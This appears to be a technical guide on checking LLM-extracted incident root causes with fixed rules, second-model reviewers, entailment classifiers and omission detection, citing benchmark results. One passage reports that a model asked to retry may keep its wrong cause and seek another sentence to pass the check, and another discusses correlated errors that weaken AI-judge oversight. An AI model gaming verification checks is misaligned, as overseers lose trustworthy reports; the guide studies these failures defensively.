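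Ellipses can hide the same change. *Verifiable by Construction* accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if its fragments appear in the source in the right order. "The configuration change … made the file upload service unreachable" would therefore pass even if the missing words were "had not". For a root-cause field, it is safer to require one unbroken quotation and to use approximate matching only to suggest which passage the model meant.

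### Numbers, dates and names

```
numbers_match(record, source):
    for each number or date in the output:
        convert it to a standard unit or date format
        fail unless the cited passage has the same value and unit,
            or a permitted formula gives it (such as end - start)
    pass

names_match(record):
    for each name of a person, place, product or component in cause:
        fail unless the span contains it or a listed alias
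    pass
```

Unit conversion lets "five and a half hours" match a source that gives only 08:30 and 14:00. The list of formulas should be short, because enough arithmetic can produce almost any number from a long report.

A correct number can still describe the wrong thing. For example, a source may describe users being unable to attach files, then state in a separate sentence, "The failure affected 100% of users." A rule that checks only the number and its noun would accept the false claim "100% of users could not create cases." A stricter rule could also compare the other words around the number, but it would reject the true claim that 100% of users could not attach files, because "attach" and "files" are in a different sentence. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers written by AI research agents, still finds exact words useful for telling a mean from a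 standard deviation. It also warns that a number the checker cannot trace is not necessarily false.

How much two numbers may differ depends on what they are used for. Google's final report gives 14:00 as the end of the outage, while an update from the same day gives 14:02. A tolerance of a few minutes would avoid a pointless alarm here, but medication doses should match exactly.

"Backend service, API, or database" fails the name check because its span contains none of the three. The first entry passes because its span includes "load balancer". The alias list should contain abbreviations such as GSLB, which Google uses for its Global Service Load Balancer. "Overload" passes because it isn't a name. The entry about the attachment feature passes because its quotation includes the feature.

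### Negation and hedges

```
sentence = the full source sentence or sentences around the span

negation_kept(record, sentence):
    fail if "not", "no evidence", "ruled out" or similar applies to
        the causal expression, and status is not "denied"
    otherwise pass

hedge_kept(record, sentence):
    fail if "suspect", "likely", "preliminary" or similar applies to
        the cause, and status is "finding"
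    otherwise pass
```

Both rules apply to the full sentence because a model can quote only part of it. From "There is no evidence that the configuration change caused the failure", a model could quote only the last six words, which match the source exactly but make a claim the source doesn't.

Google's preliminary report of 3 August poses the same problem. Its sentence about the load balancer begins with "From preliminary analysis", and a quotation could start just after those words. Checking the full sentence would catch that hedge. But an earlier paragraph also warns that the information could change as the investigation continued, and a rule that checks only one sentence would miss this. Checking the document's title for words such as "preliminary" or "draft" helps.

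The word lists need exceptions. "Not" in "could not attach files" describes the failure and doesn't deny a cause. The hedge rule should ignore "probable cause" in NTSB reports, where the phrase marks a finding.

### A causal expression in the span

```
CAUSE_FIRST  = "caused", "led to", "resulted in", "made ... unreachable"
EFFECT_FIRST = "because", "due to", "caused by", "traced back to"

causal_link(record):
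    for each causal expression in span, longest first:
        before, after = the words on either side of it
        if it is in CAUSE_FIRST:  c, e = before, after
        if it is in EFFECT_FIRST: c, e = after, before
        pass if c mentions the cause and e mentions the event
    fail
```

The first entry passes because the configuration change comes before "made … unreachable" and the file upload service comes after it. The alias list needs to treat "attach files" in the event field as equivalent to "file upload" in the source.

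"Overload" fails this rule because its quotation contains no causal expression and doesn't mention overload. It passes every earlier rule because the quotation is real and has the correct number.

The entry about the attachment feature gives the remedy as the cause. It passes the earlier rules too, because the source mentions the feature, the engineers and the switching off. It fails the causal rule only because that rule checks the evidence span. It would pass if the rule checked the model's own sentence, "Uploads failed because the attachment feature was disabled".

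The direction of the causal link also matters. Suppose the source contained "Engineers switched off the attachment feature because uploads were failing." A rule that looked only for "because" with the right words on either side would accept the feature as the cause. The pseudocode would reject that answer, because it requires the cause to come after "because". It would also reject a correct sentence that begins with "Because", so a working version needs a separate pattern for that word order.

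### Time order and links in the system

```
time_order(record):
    unknown if the time of the cause or the event is missing
    pass if the cause happened before the event began
    otherwise fail

permitted_link(record, graph):
    unknown if the cause or the affected part is not in the graph
    pass if a path in the graph leads from the cause to the affected part
    otherwise fail
```

The condensed source gives no time for switching off the feature, so the time rule returns "unknown". Google's status page lists uploads beginning to fail at 08:30 and an update at 10:03 announcing that engineers would disable attachments within the next 30 minutes. With these times, the entry fails because the supposed cause came at least 93 minutes after its effect.

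The rule must use the times when events happened, not the times when they were reported. Google first named the load balancer change on 3 August, 16 days after the outage, so a program that used the posting date would reject the right cause. Even with the full report, the rule returns "unknown" for the correct entry because Google doesn't give the time of the configuration change. Passing this rule is also only weak evidence that an entry is a cause.

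A system graph maps components and the connections through which a fault can spread. For the outage, it might link the load balancer to the upload service, and the upload service to the support page. Riddell and colleagues checked whether the paths in their models' explanations existed in such a graph. A path that does is valid, but the fault may not have spread along it. On the more complex of their two applications, when Llama 3.3 could explore the graph with tools, at least one of its three hypotheses had a valid path in 73% of cases. It named the right fault in the right place in only 1.7% of cases.

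Riddell and colleagues still recommend filters for time order and graph consistency, because models often propose causes that fail these tests. But graphs go out of date. The Google outage happened while engineers were moving servers to new addresses, and during such a change the real connections may differ from the documented ones.

### Results for the four entries

The table shows the results for the condensed source, assuming the system graph contains the load balancer, the upload service and the attachment feature.

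| Rule | Configuration change | Backend service, API, or database | Overload | Attachment feature disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid fields | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Genuine quotation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Numbers and dates | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Names | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Negation and hedges | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Causal link | Pass | **Fail** | **Fail** | **Fail** |
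| Time order | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| System graph | Pass | Unknown | Unknown | Pass |

The causal rule catches most of the errors, and it also depends more than the other rules on the source's wording.

### Correct causes that fail and wrong ones that pass

Ordinary writing often breaks the causal rule, as in two incident reports from Slack, a workplace messaging service. The first paragraph of Slack's *Trouble uploading images and files* (2025) describes failed uploads, and the cause comes two paragraphs later: "We traced this back to a misconfiguration within our file handling service". "Traced back to" is a causal expression, but the effect appears only as "this", so the rule rejects a correct cause because the span doesn't mention uploads. Extending the span to the earlier paragraphs would help, but a longer span also contains more words that can match by accident.

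Slack's *Issues with file uploads* (2024) uses no causal expression to link the cause to the failure. One sentence lists the problems, and the next is "A code change inadvertently introduced a logic error in our file handling processes." Reverting the change resolved the issue. Few readers would doubt that the code change caused the problems, but a rule that searches for causal words will miss the link, whatever words are on its list.

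Paraphrase causes false alarms too. If a model writes "an altered setting" for "a configuration change", its output may fail both the names rule and the causal rule. Each new alias fixes one such case, but a loose alias can let a wrong answer through. For example, treating "setting" and "feature" as equivalent would make it harder to tell the configuration change from the attachment feature.

A wrong cause can also pass the checks when its quotation is real. In Google's final report, the configuration change made the upload service "used by the backend service inaccessible, resulting in file uploads failing". Suppose a model gives "backend service" as the cause and quotes the whole sentence. The quotation contains the name, and the causal expression "resulting in" comes after the backend service and before the failed uploads. The graph has a link between the two services, and the time rule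 returns "unknown". The entry passes, although the backend service was affected by the fault and did not cause it. A program that analyses grammar could catch this case by requiring the cause to be the subject of the causal verb.

Grammar would not help if a model quoted "In last year's outage, a full disk made the upload service unreachable" word for word as evidence about a different outage. The full disk came before the outage under investigation, so it would also pass the time rule. To catch this error, a second model or a person has to judge which event the sentence describes.

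### How well word matching works

Simple word matching can work surprisingly well when errors introduce new words. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied short advertising lines that a language model wrote from hotel descriptions. It compared automatic scores for 120 lines with the share of readers who noticed an error in each. Each line had 19 to 22 readers, not counting those who had missed an obvious mistake in a test item.

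The share of a line's words that also appeared in the description had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the readers' judgements. This measure compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. Counting only nouns reduced the correlation to 0.41. BERTScore reached 0.57. The best method, a newer model trained to judge entailment, reached 0.67, while an older model of the same type reached only 0.08.

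Word matching probably suits the hotel task. One test item mentioned views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai, and "Hudson" is not in the description. Schmidtová and colleagues warn that negation easily confuses the method. Wrong causes are also hard to catch this way, because they often come from the same report as the right one. For example, the entry about the attachment feature shares most of its important words with the source.

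Word matching is much worse at finding omissions than at finding additions. *COVERAGE-TRACE* tested whether a summary contained a particular fact from its source, and exact matching had an AUROC of 0.512, almost the same as guessing. One likely reason is that a good summary rewords the fact, so the original words are missing whether or not the fact is there.

The two results are not directly comparable because one is a correlation and the other is an AUROC. A correlation of 0.63 also doesn't mean that the method is right 63% of the time. To use word overlap to flag unfaithful output, a team still has to choose a threshold and count the method's errors on its own documents.

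### Blocking, flagging and logging

A rule can *block* an entry from the database, *flag* it for a person to check, or *log* the result without interrupting anyone. The choice depends on how harmful the error is and how often the rule is wrong.

Missing fields and invalid statuses are worth blocking, because a correct record has neither. Missing quotations can also be blocked once the team has fixed problems with tables and special characters. Checks on numbers, names, negation, hedges and causal links should start as flags, since their false alarms depend on the writing style. A time-order failure is worth flagging if both times come from the source. Graph failures are best only logged until the team knows how complete its graph is, because a new kind of fault may follow a link nobody has recorded.

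*OpenNovelty* automatically changes "can refute" to "cannot refute" when a judgement has no verified quotation. When a root cause has no verified quotation, marking the field "needs review" is safer than changing it to "not stated", which is itself a claim about the source. If the quotation failed the check only because of a backslash, "not stated" would erase a real cause.

When asked to try again, the model may keep its wrong cause and look for another sentence that contains "due to". Limiting the number of attempts and saving the first one makes this behaviour visible.

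### Measuring false alarms

To measure a rule's false-alarm rate, a team needs outputs that people have checked against the source. The rate is the share of correct outputs that fail the rule. If 12 of 200 correct outputs fail, the rate is 6%.

Even a rule with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records are wrong, and a rule catches 40 of them but also flags 6% of the 950 correct ones. It raises 97 alarms, of which 57 are false. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop reading them carefully, so the team should report the share of alarms that are false as well as the false-positive rate.

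False alarms also add up across rules. If each of the nine rules independently stopped 2% of correct records, about 17% of correct records would fail at least one. The team should therefore measure the false-alarm rate of the whole set as well as of each rule, and separate the results by field and document type. Slack's reports would trigger many false alarms on the causal rule, whereas a standard form with the heading "Root cause" might trigger hardly any.

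Rules also need a test for wrong acceptances, because a rule that accepts everything has no false alarms. *Beyond fabrication* uses decoys, which are false matches that a good checker should reject. For incident records, a team can make its own decoys from correct entries by replacing 14:00 with 15:00, removing "suspected", swapping the cause and effect, or attaching a genuine but irrelevant quotation. Each decoy should fail a particular rule. Since the rules take little compute and give repeatable results, the team can rerun them on all the saved records and decoys whenever someone adds an alias or changes a word list, and see which results have changed.

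## Checking claims and causes with a second model

Fixed rules can accept a wrong cause, such as "backend service" or the full disk from a different outage, if the quotation attached to it is genuine. A second model can compare meanings and may catch both errors, but it also makes mistakes, sometimes the same ones as the first model.

### Splitting, searching, judging and counting

A second-model review usually has four steps:

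1. Split the output into single claims.
2. Find the source passages that bear on each claim.
3. Judge each claim as supported, contradicted or not stated.
4. Combine the judgements into a result for the whole output.

Each claim has to make sense on its own. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested 13 checkers on examples from 14 public collections. They first had a model read each statement without its document, and dropped about 42% of the examples because the statement was ambiguous or impossible to verify. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", where it is unclear what "this" refers to.

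The splitter must keep a causal claim whole and should also keep its hedge. Suppose it turns "The configuration change made the upload service unreachable" into "There was a configuration change" and "The upload service was unreachable". A source could support both statements without linking them, and the review would then pass a cause that isn't in the source.

If a report is short, the judge can read the whole text and no search is needed. In a long report, the search should look for the event as well as the proposed cause, and should also return the sentences around each match, which may contain a denial or a hedge. If the search misses the right passage, the judge will call a supported claim "not stated".

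Many test collections merge "contradicted" and "not stated" into one label, but the two errors need different corrections in a root-cause field. If the source gives another cause, that cause belongs in the field, and if it gives none, the entry should be "not stated".

The usual way to combine the judgements is the share of supported claims:

support score = supported claims / all claims

*FActScore* (2023) is a well-known method that splits a text in this way. An invented summary of the support outage shows what the share can hide:

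> On 18 July 2022, from 08:30 to 14:00 US Pacific time, customers could not attach files to support cases because engineers had switched off the attachment feature. The failure affected all users, but they could still create cases.

It contains eight claims: the date, the start, the end, the failure to attach files, the switching off, the share of users, the ability to create cases, and the cause. The condensed source supports all but the cause, so the score is 7/8, or 0.88. Adding eight more correct details would raise the score to 15/16, or 0.94, even though the cause would still be wrong. The score also depends on how the text is split into claims. Counting the start and end as one claim gives 6/7, or 0.86.

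Reporting the cause separately and rejecting the summary if any critical claim fails is safer, but it produces more false alarms, which add up across claims just as they do across rules.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a model trained to decide whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *SummaC* (2022) applied such classifiers to summaries. As Lamsiyah and colleagues describe it, the method compares every summary sentence with every source sentence. One version keeps the highest entailment score for each summary sentence and averages those scores. If a correct sentence scores 0.92 and a sentence with a wrong cause scores 0.30, the average is 0.61, so here too the individual scores are more useful than the average.

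Comparing single sentences can miss evidence that is spread across a document. One of Slack's reports describes failed uploads two paragraphs before the misconfiguration that caused them, so no single sentence entails the causal claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that entailment classifiers lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of document and tend to give lower scores to paraphrases and sentences that combine several facts.

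*MiniCheck* (2024) addressed the shortage of training data by using an LLM to write examples of supported and unsupported claims. A small model trained on these examples could match GPT-4 at checking claims against a document. A later 7-billion-parameter version was trained on 14,000 existing examples and 21,000 generated by Llama 3.1 405B.

### Question answering

Another approach generates questions from the summary, answers them using both the summary and the source, and compares the answers. *QAFactEval* (2022) improved each step, including the choice of what to ask about, and Lamsiyah and colleagues report a 14% gain on the SummaC benchmark.

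*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) describes a simpler version that needs only yes-or-no questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo writes questions about the summary, then answers each one "yes", "no" or "unknown", once from the summary and once from the source.

| Answer from the source | Answer from the summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Consistent |
| No | No | Consistent |
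| Unknown | Unknown | Weakly consistent |
| Yes | No | Inconsistent |
| No | Yes | Inconsistent |
| Unknown | Yes or no | Hallucination |
| Yes or no | Unknown | Summary lacks the information |

The method catches a false cause only if one of the questions is about the causal link. For the outage summary, asking "Did engineers switch off the attachment feature?" doesn't reveal the error, because the answer is "yes" according to both the summary and the source. Asking "Did switching off the feature cause the failure?" does reveal it, because the answer is "yes" according to the summary but "no" or "unknown" according to the source.

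At first, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote almost only questions whose answer was "yes". Gilhuly and Shahzad had it write an answer key alongside the questions so that it could vary the later questions. The key also tests the checker. If the model's answers from the summary don't match the key it wrote from the same summary, either the question or the answer is faulty.

Lamsiyah and colleagues consider question answering the most effective approach because it resembles the way people check facts and shows where the error is. But the method is slow and depends on good questions. The 2025 and 2026 comparisons described below don't include it, so they neither support nor refute that opinion.

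### Prompted LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the source, the claim and instructions, and returns a verdict. It can also quote its evidence and give a reason. Unlike a classifier that compares single sentences, it can connect a cause in one paragraph with a failure in another. However, its verdicts may change with the prompt or from one run to the next, and a large model costs much more per claim than a classifier.

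LLM judges can do poorly on unfamiliar material. Schmidtová and colleagues found them unreliable on hotel descriptions because they marked far too many errors or far too few, although simple word matching did well on the same descriptions.

In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of text. A team can set a threshold on that probability but gets no explanation.

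### Which checkers work best

Researchers often compare checkers by *balanced accuracy*, the mean of the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepts every claim gets 50%, however rare unsupported claims are.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared trained classifiers with LLM judges on four collections of summaries. GPT-4o averaged 77.4% with its best prompt, while the best trained classifier, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, reached 73.5%. Several of the paper's authors worked at Vectara, which makes one of the other classifiers tested.

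Seo and colleagues also found that large models did better, but only after cleaning the test data. Of 1,749 examples, 117 had a wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. MiniCheck ranked second of nine checkers on the original labels and fifth on the corrected ones. It fell furthest behind larger models when checking a claim required combining several facts. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 LLMs, and o1 with examples did best overall.

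The data cleaning may have favoured LLMs slightly. People inspected an example only if at least one of four LLMs disagreed with its label and three LLM judges found the reasoning sound. A wrong label that all four models accepted would have stayed in the data.

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) test a system that their company sells. It has commercial models from different providers check each claim and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. On 29,320 claims from 11 collections, it reached a balanced accuracy of 79.51%, compared with 79.45% for the best single model on the public leaderboard. The 95% confidence interval runs from 78.47% to 80.53%, so this is a tie. The five best published systems are also within one point of each other.

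The checkers differed more in their mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson ran all three models separately on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined system | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose LLM | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

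For a root-cause field, the third column matters most. Model A misses about a third of the unsupported claims and the general-purpose LLM misses about a fifth, although their balanced accuracy differs by only one point.

Some of these results also support checking a summary piece by piece. On news articles with summaries several sentences long, the combined system caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while model A, which read each summary as a whole, caught 21. Reading one sentence at a time made the difference in 8 of the 15 cases that only the combined system got right. However, the labels in this collection are doubtful, because the number of unsupported examples fell from 47 to 21 in the part that Seo and colleagues cleaned.

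Tamber and colleagues got mixed results from splitting summaries into claims. Splitting raised the average balanced accuracy of a smaller MiniCheck model from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered that of the larger one from 73.5% to 71.2%. GPT-4o did better with whole summaries, but the prompts were also different. A team should test both whole summaries and split claims on its own documents.

### Hard cases in FaithBench

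Average scores include many easy claims, but Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) built the *FaithBench* test from hard ones. They took summaries by 10 LLMs and kept the source passages on which popular detectors disagreed most often. Eleven annotators, most of them experts on hallucination, marked the errors in the final 660 summaries.

The annotators labeled a hallucination "unwanted" if it contradicted the passage or was neither supported by it nor true, "benign" if it was missing from the passage but agreed with general knowledge or common sense, and "questionable" if it was open to dispute. Even experts missed errors when working alone, and their agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, agreement on the clear cases reached 0.748 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

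The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below 50%. These scores are low partly because the test used summaries on which detectors disagreed. When two detectors disagree about a summary, one of them must be wrong, which pulls their scores towards 50%. The 58% therefore reflects accuracy on hard cases and should not be expected on ordinary summaries. Most of the passages were also short, between about 100 and 400 words, so the test doesn't show how well the detectors work on long incident reports.

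Tamber and colleagues later tested the newer o3-mini on the same collection, without the benign and questionable cases, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 69%. This rose to 84% when they first showed the model nine other summaries of the same article with the annotators' marks. A new incident report has no annotated summaries, so a team can't copy this method directly, but it can add its own marked examples to the prompt, which is closer to what Seo and colleagues did.

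A true cause that the source doesn't give is a benign hallucination by this definition, as "configuration change" is for the outage source without the cause sentence. With the annotated examples, o3-mini flagged only 34 of 84 summaries with benign hallucinations (40%), compared with 322 of 396 with unwanted ones (81%). A judge may well fail to flag an unstated cause because it is plausible and true, so it is important to ask for the passage that states it.

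### Four questions about a cause

If the reviewer only has to decide whether the source supports "Uploads failed because the attachment feature was disabled", it may answer yes because the source mentions every part of the sentence. Separate questions direct it to the link:

| Question | Attachment feature disabled | Configuration change |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source report both the proposed cause and this event? | Yes | Yes |
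| Does it link them as cause and effect? | No | Yes, with "had made … unreachable" |
| In which direction? | Engineers acted in response to the failure, so the entry reverses the order | From the change to the failure |
| With what certainty? | Not applicable | Stated as fact |
| Verdict | Unsupported | Supported as a finding |

The reviewer should quote a passage to support every "yes" and be allowed to answer "unclear". In the source, the engineers switched off the feature "while they worked on the problem", so the problem already existed.

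The questions also catch other errors. A full disk from last year's outage fails the first question because the source doesn't report it as part of this event. "Configuration change" also fails the first question if the source lacks the sentence stating the cause, since the reviewer has nothing to quote. "Backend service" fails the second because the source describes it as affected by the change. A suspected cause with the status "finding" fails the last. A reviewer that reads the whole document can also find a warning outside the quoted sentence, like the one in Google's preliminary report.

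None of the studies described here compares separate questions with a single one, and few measure causal claims. Hobbs and Hinson's system has a causal check, but they switched it off for the benchmark. The closest evidence is an older study by Tan, Desai and Sengamedu (2024), *Enhancing Fact Verification with Causal Knowledge Graphs and Transformer-Based Retrieval*. They gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model NTSB accident reports without the section on probable cause, and asked it to judge whether statements about the cause were true. Some of the false statements gave causes that, according to another LLM, had been investigated but were not part of the final conclusion.

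Mistral rejected 96% of those false causes but accepted only 47% of the true ones. Its overall accuracy was about 90%, no better than that of a program that always answers "false", because 91% of the 1,677 statements were false. A team should therefore report the results for true and false causes separately. The task also required some inference because the official conclusion was missing, so the study doesn't show how well current models check a stated cause.

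### Preference for familiar text

An LLM judge can prefer a text for reasons other than its accuracy. Researchers have found that LLM judges favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, and their own writing. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a preference for their own writing is hard to prove, because a model may rate its own text higher when that text is in fact better.

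*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) examined more than 94,000 judgements in which LLMs chose between a human's summary and a model's. For all but one of the judges, the less wording the two summaries shared, the stronger the preference for the model's. The judges preferred even small models' summaries, so better quality is a less likely explanation.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues got the opposite result using five leading models of 2026 as judges. The models ranked the human summary higher in 70% to 95% of comparisons, slightly more often than people did. The study scored informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately, and it excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries. These precautions or the newer models may explain the difference.

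A model used as a judge doesn't always favor its own text in faithfulness checks. When Tamber and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, it flagged 31 of its own responses as hallucinated and 29 of o3-mini's. The two other judges both ranked Gemini first for faithfulness.

Checking a claim requires a passage from the source, unlike choosing between summaries. It is still sensible to use a different model as the reviewer and to hide the writer's name and reasoning from it, since a fluent explanation of why the attachment feature caused the failure is not evidence that this cause appears in the source.

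### Errors that models share

A different model can still make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models' mistakes are. Its measure works like Cohen's kappa, but calculates the expected agreement from the two models' accuracy.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions. Both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and would choose the same wrong option in a third of those cases. Expected agreement is therefore about 0.65. If they actually agree on 0.75 of the questions, the similarity is (0.75 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.28. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

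Nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 others to difficult questions. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the models' accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% for Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

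*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) reached the same conclusion with other data. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. A model acting as judge accepted some wrong answers because it would have given them too, and it overrated models weaker than itself.

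A reviewer model from another company may help less than hoped. On the first leaderboard, after allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. On the second, the difference was about 7 points, and sharing an architecture added another 8. Most of the shared error remained between models that differed in both company and architecture.

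Taking a vote among models doesn't remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Tamber and colleagues also found that no majority vote beat o3-mini alone on FaithBench.

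The shared errors in these knowledge tests came from questions that models answered from memory. A reviewer has the source in front of it, which should make some shared mistakes less likely. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) compared a decision model with a leading LLM on claims that came with a document. According to Hobbs and Hinson's summary, the two were equally accurate on 495 claims but made different errors, so one could correct some of the other's mistakes.

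The writer and reviewer seem likely to share mistakes about causes, even with a source. If the writer fills a gap with the usual cause of such failures, a reviewer that learned the same pattern may accept it. In the outage example, Google's public report may even have been in both models' training data.

### Two reviewers and 1,000 causes

An invented example shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose a model extracts 1,000 causes, 50 of them unsupported. A reviewer misses 20% of the unsupported causes and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. It misses 10 errors and catches 40, and it raises about 48 false alarms, for a total of about 88 flags.

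A second reviewer with the same error rates then checks all the causes. The number of errors that both miss is:

errors left = 50 × 0.20 × share of the first reviewer's misses that the second repeats

If the first reviewer misses 10 errors and the second independently misses 20% of errors, 2 of those 10 remain. If the second instead misses 60% of those 10, 6 remain, even though each reviewer's overall accuracy is the same.

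The result also depends on whether one reviewer's objection is enough to raise a flag. The table assumes that the reviewers share false alarms to the same degree as misses.

| Rule for flagging | Errors left, independent | Errors left, 60% repeated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, 60% repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer only | 10 | 10 | 48 | 48 |
| Either reviewer objects | 2 | 6 | 93 | 67 |
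| Both reviewers object | 18 | 14 | 2 | 29 |

Rejecting a claim only when both reviewers object misses more errors than using one reviewer. Hobbs and Hinson's system has a rule of this kind, and they acknowledge that it caught fewer unsupported claims than its strictest model alone, though it also wrongly rejected fewer supported ones. For causes that will enter a database, acting on a flag from either reviewer is better, as long as people have time to check the extra flags.

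The 60% in this example is an assumption, not the 60% that Kim and colleagues report, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. A reviewer that can only accept or flag a cause can miss an unsupported one only by accepting it, so the relevant figure is how often the second reviewer misses errors that the first one missed. A team can measure this by giving both reviewers the same causes, which people have already checked. The set needs many unsupported causes, because if it has 50 and the first reviewer misses 20% of them, the estimate rests on only ten cases.

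## Finding what the summary left out

A reviewer can check every claim in a summary and still not notice what is missing. Take an invented summary of the outage, based on the source that includes the cause sentence:

> On 18 July 2022, customers could not attach files to support cases. Engineers switched off the attachment feature while they worked on the problem.

When the source supports every word of a summary, neither fixed rules nor a second model that checks claims will find an omission, because the output has no sentence about the missing fact to test. To find omissions, a checker has to start from the source and decide whether each fact belonged in the summary and whether it was included.

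### Salience and coverage in the outage summary

The team that files support cases with Google can use the table to answer both questions. The hand-written list of critical facts is used to judge salience, and the scale from 0 (absent) to 2 (directly stated) is used to score coverage.

| Fact in the source | Salience for the team | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers could not attach files | High | 2 | Covered |
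| Engineers switched off the feature while they worked | High | 2 | Covered |
| The outage ran from 08:30 to 14:00 | High | 0 | Omission |
| It affected 100% of users | High | 0 | Omission |
| Customers could still create cases | High | 0 | Omission |
| A load balancer change was the cause | Low | 0 | Rightly left out |

For a Google engineer who wants to prevent a repeat, the last row would be the most serious omission of all.

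With a list like this, an evaluator only has to check whether the summary covers the facts on it. For facts not on the list, automatic methods differ mainly in how they estimate salience, and some don't estimate it at all.

### Learning salience from past summaries

*OmitEHR* learns to identify important sentences in clinical notes by using summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs were widely used. For 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one academic medical centre, GPT-5-mini compared each sentence in the notes with the clinician's account of the hospital stay, at a one-off cost of $678. A much smaller model then learned to predict, from the notes alone, which sentences had a counterpart in that account. For each sentence, it uses the other sentences from the admission, the section heading, the time until discharge and how often the sentence recurs.

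For a new summary, the program follows four steps:

1. Score every source sentence for salience.
2. Keep the 100 highest-scoring sentences, ignoring exact repeats.
3. Ask an LLM how well the summary covers each one, from 0 to 2.
4. List the sentences with a coverage of 0 as candidate omissions, the most salient first.

Only the third step needs an LLM, and it never handles more than 100 sentences, so a longer record adds little to the cost. The table compares this pipeline with one that also uses an LLM to score every sentence for salience. The figures are means per summary, and the last column gives the total cost and time for all steps.

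| LLM | *OmitEHR* | LLM for salience and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | $0.03, 17.7 seconds | $0.16, 28 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.13, 19.5 seconds | $0.87, 33 seconds |

With the cheaper model, the saving is about 13 cents per summary. Few hospitals would choose a pipeline for that alone, so the number of real omissions each one finds matters more.

### The blinded review of 25 admissions

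To test this, the developers ran both pipelines on the 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each admission, the two clinicians independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each pipeline.

| Result | *OmitEHR* | LLM for salience and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (5.64 per summary) | 83 (3.32 per summary) |
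| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 (2.84 per summary) | 17 (0.68 per summary) |
| Admissions with an omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

The advantage is larger by the stricter count, which makes it more convincing. But it disappears if a reviewer has time for only one candidate per summary, since at least one clinician confirmed the top candidate in 48% of cases for *OmitEHR* and 52% for the other pipeline. When clinicians rejected a candidate, they usually considered it unimportant and less often found that the summary already covered it.

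The comparison has some weak points. The all-LLM pipeline used GPT-5-mini to judge salience, and a stronger model might have done better. Each candidate came with a short LLM-written note on its background, which could have influenced the clinicians. The developers also didn't mix in sentences that were clearly not omissions, so it's unclear how often the clinicians would have confirmed one by mistake.

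A separate test of salience alone was inconclusive. When the labels came from GPT-5-mini, *OmitEHR* ranked the sentences of an admission slightly better than GPT-5-mini did when asked to judge salience (AUROC 0.828 against 0.806). On 300 sentences labelled by clinicians, GPT-5-mini scored higher (0.857 against 0.820), but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence for the learned model therefore comes mostly from the 25 admissions.

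### Omissions that the search misses

The review doesn't show what share of all omissions the search found, because measuring that would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences per admission. On average, the top 100 sentences contained 52% of the sentences in an admission that had any counterpart in the clinician's summary. An average admission has more than 200 such sentences, so even a perfect ranking couldn't fit them all within the 100-sentence limit. When the developers counted only facts that the clinician had stated directly, and retrained the model to match, the top 100 contained 79%.

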